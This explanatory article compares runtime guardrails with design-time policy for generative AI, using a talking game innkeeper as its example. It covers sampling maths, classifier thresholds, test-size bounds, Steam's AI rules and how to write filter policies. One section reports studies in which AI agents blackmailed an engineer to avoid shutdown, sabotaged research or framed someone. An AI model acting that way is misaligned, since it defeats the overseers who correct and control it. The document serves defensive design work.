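# Runtime guardrails and design-time policy for generative AI: checking content while people interact with it

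## Content finished before release and content generated during use

Runtime guardrails and design-time policy are two ways to control what a generative AI system produces. Generative AI is software that composes text, speech, images or other material on request. Design-time policy covers the rules and choices a developer fixes before releasing a product. A runtime guardrail checks the system's inputs or outputs while people are using the product, and can allow, change or block them.

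How much runtime guardrails and design-time policy can each do depends largely on when the content is created. Pre-generated content is AI-made material that exists in its final form before release, such as a painted background or a recorded line, so a reviewer can examine every item. Live-generated content is created while someone is using the product, so nobody can read it beforehand. Developers who sell games on Steam declare their AI content in these two categories in Valve's *Content Survey*, but the distinction applies equally to tutoring programs and customer-service assistants.

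### An innkeeper with 200 lines

Suppose a studio is making a fantasy game with an innkeeper called Oda. In the first version, Oda has 200 lines, which a writer drafted with an AI tool and a synthetic voice recorded months before release. At fifteen words a line, the part is about 3,000 words. An editor can read that in a quarter of an hour and has time to discuss doubtful lines with colleagues. If the editor cuts a joke about a guest's weight, no player will ever hear it. Some problems can still get through, such as a cheerful greeting that plays just after Oda's son has died in the story. But the studio knows everything Oda can say, so the testers only have to check when each line plays.

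In the second version, the studio replaces the recordings with a large language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Players talk to Oda through a microphone, software turns their speech into text, the model composes a reply instead of picking one from a list, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Epic Games offers similar conversational characters to people who build worlds in Fortnite. Oda's dialogue is now unscripted. A player can ask about the stew, a real election, or a real friend who has stopped eating, and nobody at the studio has written an answer to any of these questions.

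### How the model builds a reply

A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. To get a reply from Oda, the software assembles a context from the studio's instructions about who Oda is, the conversation so far and the player's latest question. The model calculates a raw score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a procedure called a decoder selects one token, and the software adds that token to the context. The process repeats with the longer context until the reply is complete.

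Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one such step with four candidates. The formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the raw score of candidate i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. Raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent at a temperature of 1. Hydari and Iqbal's candidates are the possible moves of a customer-support assistant, but the arithmetic is the same if Oda has just said "Tonight's stew is mostly" and the candidates are "mutton", "barley", "turnip" and a swear word. A decoder that samples will draw one of the four at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the swear word turns up about once in fifty times. At a temperature of 0.5 it turns up about once in a thousand times, and at 2 about eight times in a hundred. Turning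 the temperature down makes the unlikely word rarer and does not get rid of it.

Sampling is the most obvious reason two players who ask the same question hear different answers. Small early differences grow because each token becomes part of the context for the next one. The contexts usually differ too, for example when one player has been haggling with Oda for ten minutes and the other has just walked in. The servers have a smaller effect. They process requests in batches, and batch size and chip type slightly alter the numerical results. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) show that these changes hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but are significant for tokens between 0.2 and 0.8 and can change the text at temperatures above zero.

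The studio could switch sampling off and always take the most probable token. Under fixed conditions the same context would then yield the same reply, although Hydari and Iqbal point out that text produced this way can become repetitive. The studio still could not check every reply before release, as it could with the 200 lines, because players supply part of the context and can say anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ sequences of twenty tokens, or roughly 10⁹⁴. Nearly all of these are gibberish that the model would practically never produce, but the rest are still far more than any editor could read.

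Since the tokens come one after another, the studio must also decide when the player starts to hear them. By default, OpenAI's servers generate the whole reply before sending any of it. With streaming, described in *Streaming API responses*, they send the beginning while the model is still generating the rest. Streaming suits a spoken character, since a long silence after every question would spoil the conversation. But OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes checking harder, because a fragment of a reply can be difficult to evaluate. If Oda has got as far as "take the whole bottle", the sentence may be about cider or about sleeping pills. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), a developer can hold the reply back until the check has finished, which delays it, or release the words at once and accept an exposure window, the interval between a violation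 reaching the user and the system stopping it.

### What the studio fixes in advance

Design-time policy for Oda starts with written content rules. The studio might allow Oda to swear mildly but not to mock a player's body or give medical advice. It will probably also decide what the model can do besides talk, such as hand out gold or unlock a door.

The company that makes a model usually does most of its training. Typically, people rate sample answers, and the training procedure then makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes safeguards of this type as "baked into the model parameters", the numbers inside the model that determine its output. It calls human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour, partly because an answer that helps in one context can do harm in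 another. A company training a general-purpose model cannot know that someone will later use it to play a medieval innkeeper in conversation with a twelve-year-old.

The studio therefore adds character instructions: Oda is fifty-eight, has never left the valley, knows nothing of the modern world and answers in under thirty words. These instructions enter the context as tokens ahead of the conversation and, like everything else in the context, shift the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The shift can be very large, but an instruction against medical advice removes no words from the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't rule out that advice the way cutting a line from a script rules out the line.

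OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a product with hostile input, and trying a wide range of other inputs. Pre-release review can cover the recorded Oda's entire part, but testing the live Oda covers only a sample of what players will hear. If testers hold 5,000 conversations and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, assuming players behave like the testers. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 600 violations.

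### One message on its way through a guardrail

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses the term "runtime guardrail" only for mechanisms that intervene during execution by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. This excludes policy documents and later audits. Koch is writing about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but the definition also fits a character's speech fairly well.

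NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for NeMo Guardrails, a software library for building such checks, describes the order in which they run. Suppose a player asks Oda, "What do you make of the fat man by the fire?" The input check inspects the question before the model receives it, and can pass, alter or reject it. The question is rude but contains little to reject, so it passes. The model replies with a cruel remark about the man's size. The output check inspects the remark before it reaches the player, and can pass, edit or block it. It blocks the remark, and the player instead hears, "I don't gossip about guests." The studio wrote that sentence months ago, so in this case the player hears a prewritten line rather than a generated one. Other systems have more stages. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, classifies the user's intent and retrieves relevant knowledge in two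 separate steps between the input and output checks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives chat applications with millions of users as an example of where it is impractical for a person to check outputs, because the decisions come too quickly. Software therefore does the checking, using rules set beforehand. Before it handles any message, the NVIDIA library loads a configuration that defines the checks. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the output check uses a language model to compare each reply with an allowlist, which specifies what the system's replies should look like, and a blocklist of prohibited behaviour, such as disclosing confidential information.

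A guardrail's rules are thus written at design time, and "runtime" refers only to when the check runs. A design-time rule shapes or reviews the system before any particular reply exists, whereas a guardrail judges one reply as it occurs and determines what happens to it. The guardrail does not change the model, which may produce the same cruel remark for the next player. The studio can use a single rule in both places, putting "do not mock anyone's body" into Oda's instructions and into the policy for the output check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe this sort of layering across training, deployment and later monitoring in *International AI Safety Report*, an update that preceded the 2026 edition. They reason that every known safeguard has flaws, and that when one fails another may still succeed.

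### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

The output check has to distinguish a cruel remark from a merely gruff one. Most guardrails do this with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and many classifiers produce a score before they produce a verdict. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several written categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher number means greater confidence that the text belongs in the category. Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that moves an email to the spam folder if its score is above the chosen value. The studio would pick Oda's threshold before release, along with everything else, but might have to revisit it later. OpenAI tells developers who build their own policies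 on its scores that they may need to recalibrate as it upgrades the model.

A classifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable reply. OpenAI notes that refusals are a source of false alarms because a refusal may discuss what it refuses. For example, Oda's "I'll not tell you how to poison a man" could set off the filter.

Suppose Oda gives 1,000 replies, and careful readers later find 40 violations among them. The invented counts below show how one classifier might perform at three thresholds.

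| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| Violations missed | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| False alarms | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Acceptable replies passed | 900 | 940 | 958 |
| Recall | 90% | 75% | 45% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 6.25% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The measures in the lower half follow Google's definitions. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches, so at a threshold of 0.8 it is 30 out of 40. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are violations, 30 out of 50. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that the classifier wrongly flags, 20 out of 960. F1 combines recall and precision into a single figure, their harmonic mean:

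F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure here. At 0.8 it is 97 percent, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 96 percent.

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops six more violations but also forty more harmless replies. F1 falls, but it doesn't reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, so a studio with many young players might reasonably prefer the lower threshold.

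Scores also depend on what the test set contained. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a guard model, which is a separate model that judges whether text breaks a content policy. On a set of 813 unsafe responses, its largest version had a recall of 95.1 percent and an F1 of 97.5 percent. Because the set contained no acceptable responses, false alarms were impossible and precision had to be 100 percent, so the F1 is just the recall put through the formula above. In a different test, on harmless responses whose wording resembles unsafe requests, the same version wrongly flagged 4.5 percent.

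## Deciding what can be settled before release

The usual argument for filtering live output is broadly right, but each of its four steps needs qualifying, and some products do not need the filter. First, an editor can read all of a finished script. Second, a model's replies depend on what users say, so testers see only a sample of them. Third, users enter inputs that the tests did not contain, and some of the replies break the rules. Fourth, only a mechanism that runs during the conversation can stop those replies before they reach anyone.

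### Reading a script and sampling a conversation

A finite script can still be too long for anyone to read in full. If the studio used an AI tool to write two million lines for a whole town, an editor working at the pace of Oda's 200 lines would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. A studio that skims a few hundred lines and ships the rest is relying on a sample, much as it would with live dialogue. But because these lines don't change, the studio can run a classifier over all of them overnight, set the threshold very low, and delete anything doubtful. False alarms will remove a few good lines, but players won't notice that they're missing.

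Live replies vary with the exact wording of the question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares the probability of a harmful reply to harmful queries with the probability for 25 rewrites of them, which the researchers produced with xAI's language model Grok-3. Small changes that kept the meaning could shift the probability, so an estimate for a single query was a poor guide to the tested model's behaviour. If a tester asks Oda how much nightshade is dangerous and gets a sensible answer, the studio has learned little about how Oda will answer a player who says a friend has eaten some berries.

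The same experiments also support testing. By combining estimates from many queries, the researchers could accurately approximate the risk on queries they had not tried. A sample can therefore be informative about conversations outside it if they resemble the ones in it.

Testing each question once is not enough either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a query can have a low but nonzero probability of producing bad output that only shows up after repeated sampling. If a question draws a bad reply once in 1,000 times, a tester who asks it once will almost certainly see a good one, but if 20,000 players ask it in a month, about twenty will get a bad one.

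### What a clean test allows

The limit of about 6 in 10,000 for 5,000 clean test conversations comes from a short calculation. Let p be the share of all conversations that contain a violation, and let n be the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

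(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. A game with a million conversations a day could then have up to 300 violations a day and still be consistent with the test. At 99 percent confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6 in 10,000, or about 460 violations a day.

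The 300 is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true number might be zero. The table shows how often a test of 10,000 conversations would find no failures at different true rates.

| True violations per million conversations | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

A game that produces a thousand violations a day would almost certainly fail the test before release, but one that produces a hundred a day would pass more than a third of the time. The testers would need three million conversations without a violation to lower the bound to one a day, which is three days of the finished game's traffic.

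The calculation also assumes that each test conversation is independent evidence. A team might reach 10,000 by taking 400 situations and rewording each one 25 times. If the rewordings of a situation tend to pass or fail together, the test provides less evidence than 10,000 independent conversations would. If they always do, the team has in effect tested only 400 conversations, and the bound is 3/400, or 7,500 violations a day. Real tests fall between these two cases, since wording makes some difference.

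The 3/n bound also holds only if whoever reads the test conversations catches every violation. If the studio instead uses a classifier with a recall of 75 percent, the bound becomes 3/(0.75n), or 4/n, and the limit goes from 300 to 400 a day. The model, temperature, character instructions and conversation length must stay the same as in the test. Length matters because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so five-minute tests are a poor guide to two-hour sessions.

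### Players who do not behave like testers

The assumption most likely to fail is that players will say the same sorts of things as testers, in the same proportions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* writes this failure as D_eval ≠ D_deploy, meaning that evaluation queries come from a different distribution than queries after release.

Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary conversations with Oda contains a violation, but one in twenty does when the player pretends to be Oda's dead son. No tester thought of this, and no player does on release day, so a million conversations contain about ten violations. Then a popular video demonstrates the trick, and one player in a hundred copies it. Those 10,000 conversations contain about 500 violations. The model and its instructions haven't changed, and the original test accurately measured how the game behaved before the video. Players share the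 replies that shock or amuse them, so the inputs that produce violations are the ones most likely to spread.

Developers can make their tests more realistic by simulating deployment, which means running the new model on contexts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes ordinary test suites as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real ones that developers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. These suites are useful for stress-testing, but they can miss whole kinds of use, and their results may correlate poorly with what happens after release. Simulating deployment gives a better estimate of how common a problem will be. A studio releasing its first conversational character has no record of real use to draw on, though a small public trial would provide one. Even a good record covers only past players, and later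 players may behave differently.

Models can also perform worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations with the same models making comparable decisions in production. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the evaluation's purpose. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

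These were agents, not game characters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to Oda. But a studio can't reliably forecast failures by multiplying a test suite's failure rate by the expected traffic, or assume it knows whether that forecast is too high or too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

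### Where Steam draws the line

Valve has had to write rules that distinguish finished content from live content for a store that thousands of developers use. Its first difficulties with AI were about copyright. In June 2023, as GameFromScratch recounts, Valve rejected a game whose AI-made art appeared to rely on other people's copyrighted material, and gave the developer one chance to remove it. The developer edited out the art and resubmitted the game. Valve still declined it and offered a refund, because it was unclear whether the AI tool had sufficient rights to its training data, which a reviewer could not have determined by looking at the game's pictures.

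In January 2024 Valve said it could now release "the vast majority" of games that use AI, according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. Developers would have to describe their use of AI in the survey they fill out before review, under separate headings for pre-generated and live-generated content.

For pre-generated content, the developer promises that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and that it matches its marketing. Valve then reviews the AI output as it does any other content. The same rules apply to live-generated content, but the developer must also tell Valve what guardrails will keep the AI from generating illegal material. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI Content on Steam* reports that Valve uses these answers in its review and that the game's store page will include much of what the developer discloses. Completing the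 survey doesn't exempt a game from Steam's content rules.

Valve also added a way for players to report illegal material in games that generate content during play. Players use the Steam overlay, a panel that appears on top of the running game, to report anything that appropriate guardrails should have caught. A report can lead Valve to act against a game, but by then the player has already seen the material.

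The guardrail requirement is fairly light. It concerns illegal content, so a studio that wants to stop Oda from mocking a guest's weight has to set that rule itself. Studios describe their game's guardrails in the survey, which specifies no error rate or test that the guardrails must meet.

Valve does not release games that generate adults-only sexual content live, whatever guardrails they have, although it accepts such content when it is finished before release. Valve says its review of this material aims to enforce legal limits, respect game makers' creative freedom and meet customers' expectations. It says live generation could affect its ability to meet these aims, and that the legal and customer risks are too substantial "at this time". This reasoning fits the sampling problem well, because a clean test of 10,000 images gives little assurance if even one illegal image is unacceptable.

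In January 2026 Valve reworded the form. The earlier text covered any content created with the help of AI tools during development, so it was unclear whether a programmer's code assistant counted. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to disclose pre-made AI material only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use* quotes Valve's explanation that many development environments now have AI tools built in, and that efficiency gains from them are not the focus. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* describes a separate question about whether the game creates images, audio, text or other content during play. Developers who answer yes must still declare their guardrails. Under the new wording, Oda's studio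 must disclose an AI-painted portrait of Oda and explain what checks Oda's live speech, but it needn't mention the assistant that helped write the inventory code.

### How far trained behaviour carries

A filter has less to catch if the model seldom breaks the rules. How far a studio can count on this depends on whether the model's good behaviour carries over to situations its training did not include.

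In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier researchers had placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues used three similar tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material and retested them.

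| Additional training material | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An assistant resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the assistant reasoning about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| An assistant advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

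Examples of the right action had only a modest effect, even though each showed an assistant resisting a temptation very like those in the tests. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The advice conversations matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, although the user has the dilemma in them and the model only discusses it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate went back up to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

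The researchers also ran separate automated audits covering a wider range of misconduct. In these audits, training on scenarios that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who trains a model on close copies of a test may therefore get an excellent score from a model that is hardly better in other situations, and can no longer use that test to judge how the model behaves in general.

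In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models failed when they worked as agents with tools. A model's safety training may also not cover a fantasy tavern like Oda's. In the study's sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model partly detaches from the character it learned in safety training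 and falls back on patterns from its earlier training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved machines. Naming the model Oda might have a similar effect. The study did not test characters like Oda, and sabotage is very different from insulting a guest's size, so it makes sense to test the model in character instead of relying on results for the plain assistant.

Later work at Anthropic is more pessimistic overall. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This broad judgement, from a statement of research priorities, carries less weight than a controlled comparison. But it comes from a team that investigates misconduct by current models,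 and it appeared seven months after the more encouraging results. Earlier training may be one source of trouble. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models that received identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. A studio that moves its fine-tuning data to a new model therefore can't assume that it will get the same Oda.

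*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers the best evidence for optimism. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with many turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, which gave the agents something to optimise. No public benchmark exists for an innkeeper's tact, but a studio could build a small one.

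These results suggest that good training can remove most of the violations a filter would otherwise have to catch, but that nobody can yet predict where the rest will occur. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Kutasov and colleagues' tests for this kind of misconduct, but they similarly caution that the score doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

Better training also weakens the case for a filter because the filter then catches fewer violations but wrongly blocks about as many acceptable replies. Suppose training brings Oda's violations down to 15 in a million replies. A filter with a recall of 75 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent would catch about 11 of them and wrongly block about 21,000 acceptable replies. Players would be better off without the filter if the violations are mild swear words, but if they are encouragement to self-harm, the studio might accept the interruptions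 or look for a more precise filter.

### Designs that need no live filter

A studio can also avoid the problem by limiting what the model can say. In one common design, players speak freely, but the model only chooses among approved lines. It reads the player's question and returns the number of one of Oda's 200 recordings, so Oda can't say anything an editor hasn't read, however cleverly a player argues.

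The model can still choose badly. "More for the rest of us, then" is a good joke about a guest who skips the stew, but a terrible reply to a player who says a friend has stopped eating. The studio can test for this because the number of combinations is limited. If it sorts players' remarks into 50 kinds of situation, there are 10,000 pairings of situation and line, and a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each will finish in about 28 hours. The studio can then bar the bad pairings and keep a few neutral lines for remarks that fit no category. The sorting will sometimes go wrong, which is one reason to keep the neutral lines bland.

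Templates give more variety. Thirty sentence patterns with a choice of 20 dishes and 12 adjectives make 7,200 sentences, which an editor can still read. If a template also includes the player's name, the editor can't check every sentence before release, because players can call themselves anything. The studio can also have a model write thousands of replies to common questions during development and ship only those that pass review.

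For narrow tasks, developers can restrict the decoder. Before each draw, the software sets the raw score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so p_i is zero for those tokens and they cannot appear at any temperature. If Oda is haggling over a room, the software can allow only whole prices from 3 to 9 coins, and prewritten lines can announce the result. The method works for prices, menu choices and yes-or-no answers. It is much less useful against cruelty, because a cruel remark such as "we'll need a second chair for you" contains no word a studio would want to ban.

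Finally, a developer can leave out a whole category of content, as Valve does with live adults-only material. This works if the product cannot produce it. Telling a free-talking Oda to avoid medicine isn't enough, because the model can still produce medical advice.

These designs limit what a product can do. Players will eventually notice that Oda has only 200 things to say, and a tutoring program with fixed answers can mark a sum but may not be able to explain a pupil's particular mistake. For many products, though, open-ended conversation is a minor attraction, and a developer who gives it up also saves the cost of building and maintaining a filter.

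### Sorting the features

A studio can make the decision separately for each feature, in this order:

1. List every feature that shows or speaks generated content, and note what the user can put into it.
2. If the content doesn't have to respond to the user's own words, generate it before release and review it.
3. If it does have to respond, try approved lines, templates or a restricted decoder. If one of these is good enough, review the possible outputs and test how the system chooses among them.
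4. For whatever is left, describe the worst reply a user could plausibly receive. Do not generate the content live if the law or the platform forbids it, or if a single such reply would be unacceptable and no available check can reliably stop it. Steam's rules are only one example of a platform's limits, and Epic has its own for people who create characters in Fortnite.
5. Check the remaining features live. Decide how many violations a day would be tolerable, and use the 3/n rule to work out how much testing it would take to support that figure. For a million conversations and a limit of 30 violations, the answer is 100,000 clean conversations. If the possible harm is trivial and the tests support the limit without a filter, the studio may reasonably rely on user reports instead.

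Applied to Oda, the procedure might give these results.

| Feature | What the player can put in | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Painted tavern and recorded greetings | Nothing | Review beforehand |
| Haggling over a room | Free speech, but the model can only return a price | Review beforehand |
| Letter addressed to the player | A name | Review the text beforehand and check the name live |
| Gossip about the village | Free speech | Check live |
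| Advice about a real illness or crisis | Free speech | Do not generate live; play a reviewed reply |
| Adults-only romance | Free speech | Do not generate live |

The decision about illness still depends on a live check, because players can raise the subject in the middle of village gossip and the software has to detect it before giving the reviewed reply. The simplest way to avoid that check is to remove free conversation from the game.

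The studio should go through the list again when it changes the model, adds a language or starts to attract younger players. On Steam it may also have to reopen its survey. After approval, developers can change their answers only by contacting Valve's support staff, with a summary of what is new and instructions for a tester to find it. Those instructions are easy to write for a new quest, but replacing the model behind Oda could change any conversation, so the best the studio can offer the tester is a list of questions to try.

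## Writing rules that a live filter can apply

Oda's village gossip has to be checked live against a rule. "No harmful content" is a sensible aim, but it doesn't settle whether Oda may call a guest a drunk. Two careful reviewers could disagree and both believe they were following the rule. A live filter has to decide in a fraction of a second, without asking anyone what the rule meant. OpenAI, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filtering that is too broad.

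### From a principle to a label

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that reads a written policy together with the text it judges. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions on how to answer, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and four to six short borderline examples, some violating and some acceptable. This advice would also suit a policy for human moderators.

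The rule "do not mock anyone's body" leaves open whether Oda may call someone "the big man by the fire". A more usable version would define mockery as a remark that invites the listener to laugh at or despise someone's weight, face, age or disability, and would allow plain descriptions that help a player find a person. It would permit "The big man by the fire is the miller" but not "That's the miller, we've had to reinforce the bench".

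OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". If the rule is that Oda "usually" doesn't mock guests, the filter can't determine when the exception applies, so the studio should write the exception down. The policy should also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

Severity levels let the studio respond differently to different violations. OpenAI's sample policy on spam has four levels (harmless messages, unsolicited advertising, aggressive promotion and fraud), and only fraud calls for escalation. The sample also labels what a text contains separately from what its writer asks for, so "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" counts as a request for spam rather than as spam. Likewise, a player who asks Oda for a cruel joke hasn't told one, so the studio could let the request through and check Oda's answer.

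The extra detail can make a filter much more accurate. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a filter that stops AI coding tools from leaking confidential data. On 927 prompts, a model with the full written policy was right 96.8 percent of the time, against 64.6 percent with a one-line rule. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text resulted in 61.4 percent, so length alone didn't help. Leaks are easier to define than cruelty, so a studio shouldn't expect the same accuracy for dialogue. It should also limit the policy's length, because OpenAI's early tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can handle about 10,000.

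### A villain in a game open to 13-year-olds

Oda seldom has a good reason to threaten anyone. Suppose the same game also has Baron Hask, who robs the valley and talks to players without a script, and that the game is open to anyone aged 13 or over. The studio wants Hask to threaten and insult people in character. Hask may not use slurs, give dangerous instructions or play along with talk of self-harm. The policy might read as follows:

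1. Judge Hask's reply together with the player's last three messages. Return one label from 0 to 3 and the number of the rule that applies.
2. A "slur" is a word that demeans people for their real race, nationality, religion, disability, sex, gender or sexual orientation. "Dangerous instructions" are details that someone could follow outside the game to hurt a person, such as a real substance with an amount. "Talk of self-harm" is any sign that the player, or someone the player knows, may want to hurt or kill themselves.
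3. Label 0, allow: threats against the player's character, including threats of death; insults to the character's courage, skill, manners or loyalty; boasts about crimes, without dangerous instructions.
4. Label 1, unclear: the reply may break a rule, but the messages don't settle it. Block the reply and save it for a person to review.
5. Label 2, block: any slur, even misspelt or in a quotation; dangerous instructions, even for a fictional purpose; mockery of anyone's body; threats or insults aimed at the real player, such as remarks about the player's school or family.
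6. Label 3, block and play the reviewed crisis message: any reply to talk of self-harm, however kind. If it is unclear whether the player means self-harm, use label 3.
7. If several labels fit, use the highest.

The examples come in pairs, so that each shows where a boundary runs.

| Boundary | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening the character or the player | "I'll burn your mill and hang you from what's left." | "I'll find out which school you go to." |
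| Insulting the character or the player | "You fight like a goat in a sack." | "No wonder your class laughs when you read aloud." |
| Insult or slur | "Crawl home, you gutless valley rat." | The same sentence with an ethnic slur in place of "valley rat" |
| Menace or instructions | "One of these cups is poisoned. Choose." | A line naming a real poison, the dose and a drink that hides the taste |
| Death in the story or self-harm | "Nobody will mourn you," after the player says "I'd rather die than kneel to you" | "Nobody will mourn you," after the player says "I don't think anyone would miss me" |

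With these examples, the policy is about 500 tokens long. Hask's words in the last row are the same in both columns, and only the player's message shows which label is right. A filter that checked only the reply would have to either always block the line or always allow it. The player in the right-hand column may be speaking in character, so the crisis message could be a false alarm. The policy accepts this risk because an unwanted crisis message spoils a scene, while failing to send one could leave a child in distress talking to a villain.

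Rule 6 also blocks kind replies, so the filter only has to recognise the player's message, without judging whether a generated answer to a child in crisis is good enough.

OpenAI recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person for review. In a live conversation the reviewer will answer too late, so rule 4 also needs to specify what the filter does in the meantime. When a case is unclear, OpenAI's spam policy lowers the severity by one level, which is reasonable for advertising, while Hask's self-harm policy does the opposite.

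The studio could instead start from a ready-made policy. OpenAI's set for teenagers covers six subjects, including romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. A studio with a villain would have to check how much menace the roleplay policy allows. Whichever draft it uses, the studio should have two writers separately label the same hundred lines before giving the policy to software. If the writers disagree about a line, the definition probably needs more work.

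### Three ways to put the policy into a detector

The simplest detector is a word list. Software blocks any reply that contains a listed word. This is fast and costs little to run, and anyone can see why a line was blocked. A list works for Hask's slurs, since most are known words that Hask never needs. It fails on the rest of the policy, because Hask is allowed to say "hang" and "poison", and "Nobody will mourn you" contains no suspicious word. OpenAI notes that keyword rules handle clear-cut cases well but can struggle with satire and coded language.

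Another option is to train a classifier on examples generated from the written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed this method at Anthropic to block information about chemical and other weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of forbidden and permitted topics, not Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The training works in stages:

1. The developers list forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry.
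2. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions on all these topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the data with the wrong label.
4. Software multiplies the examples by rewording them, translating them and disguising them with known jailbreaks.
5. The developers train a language model on the labelled examples until it can score new text.

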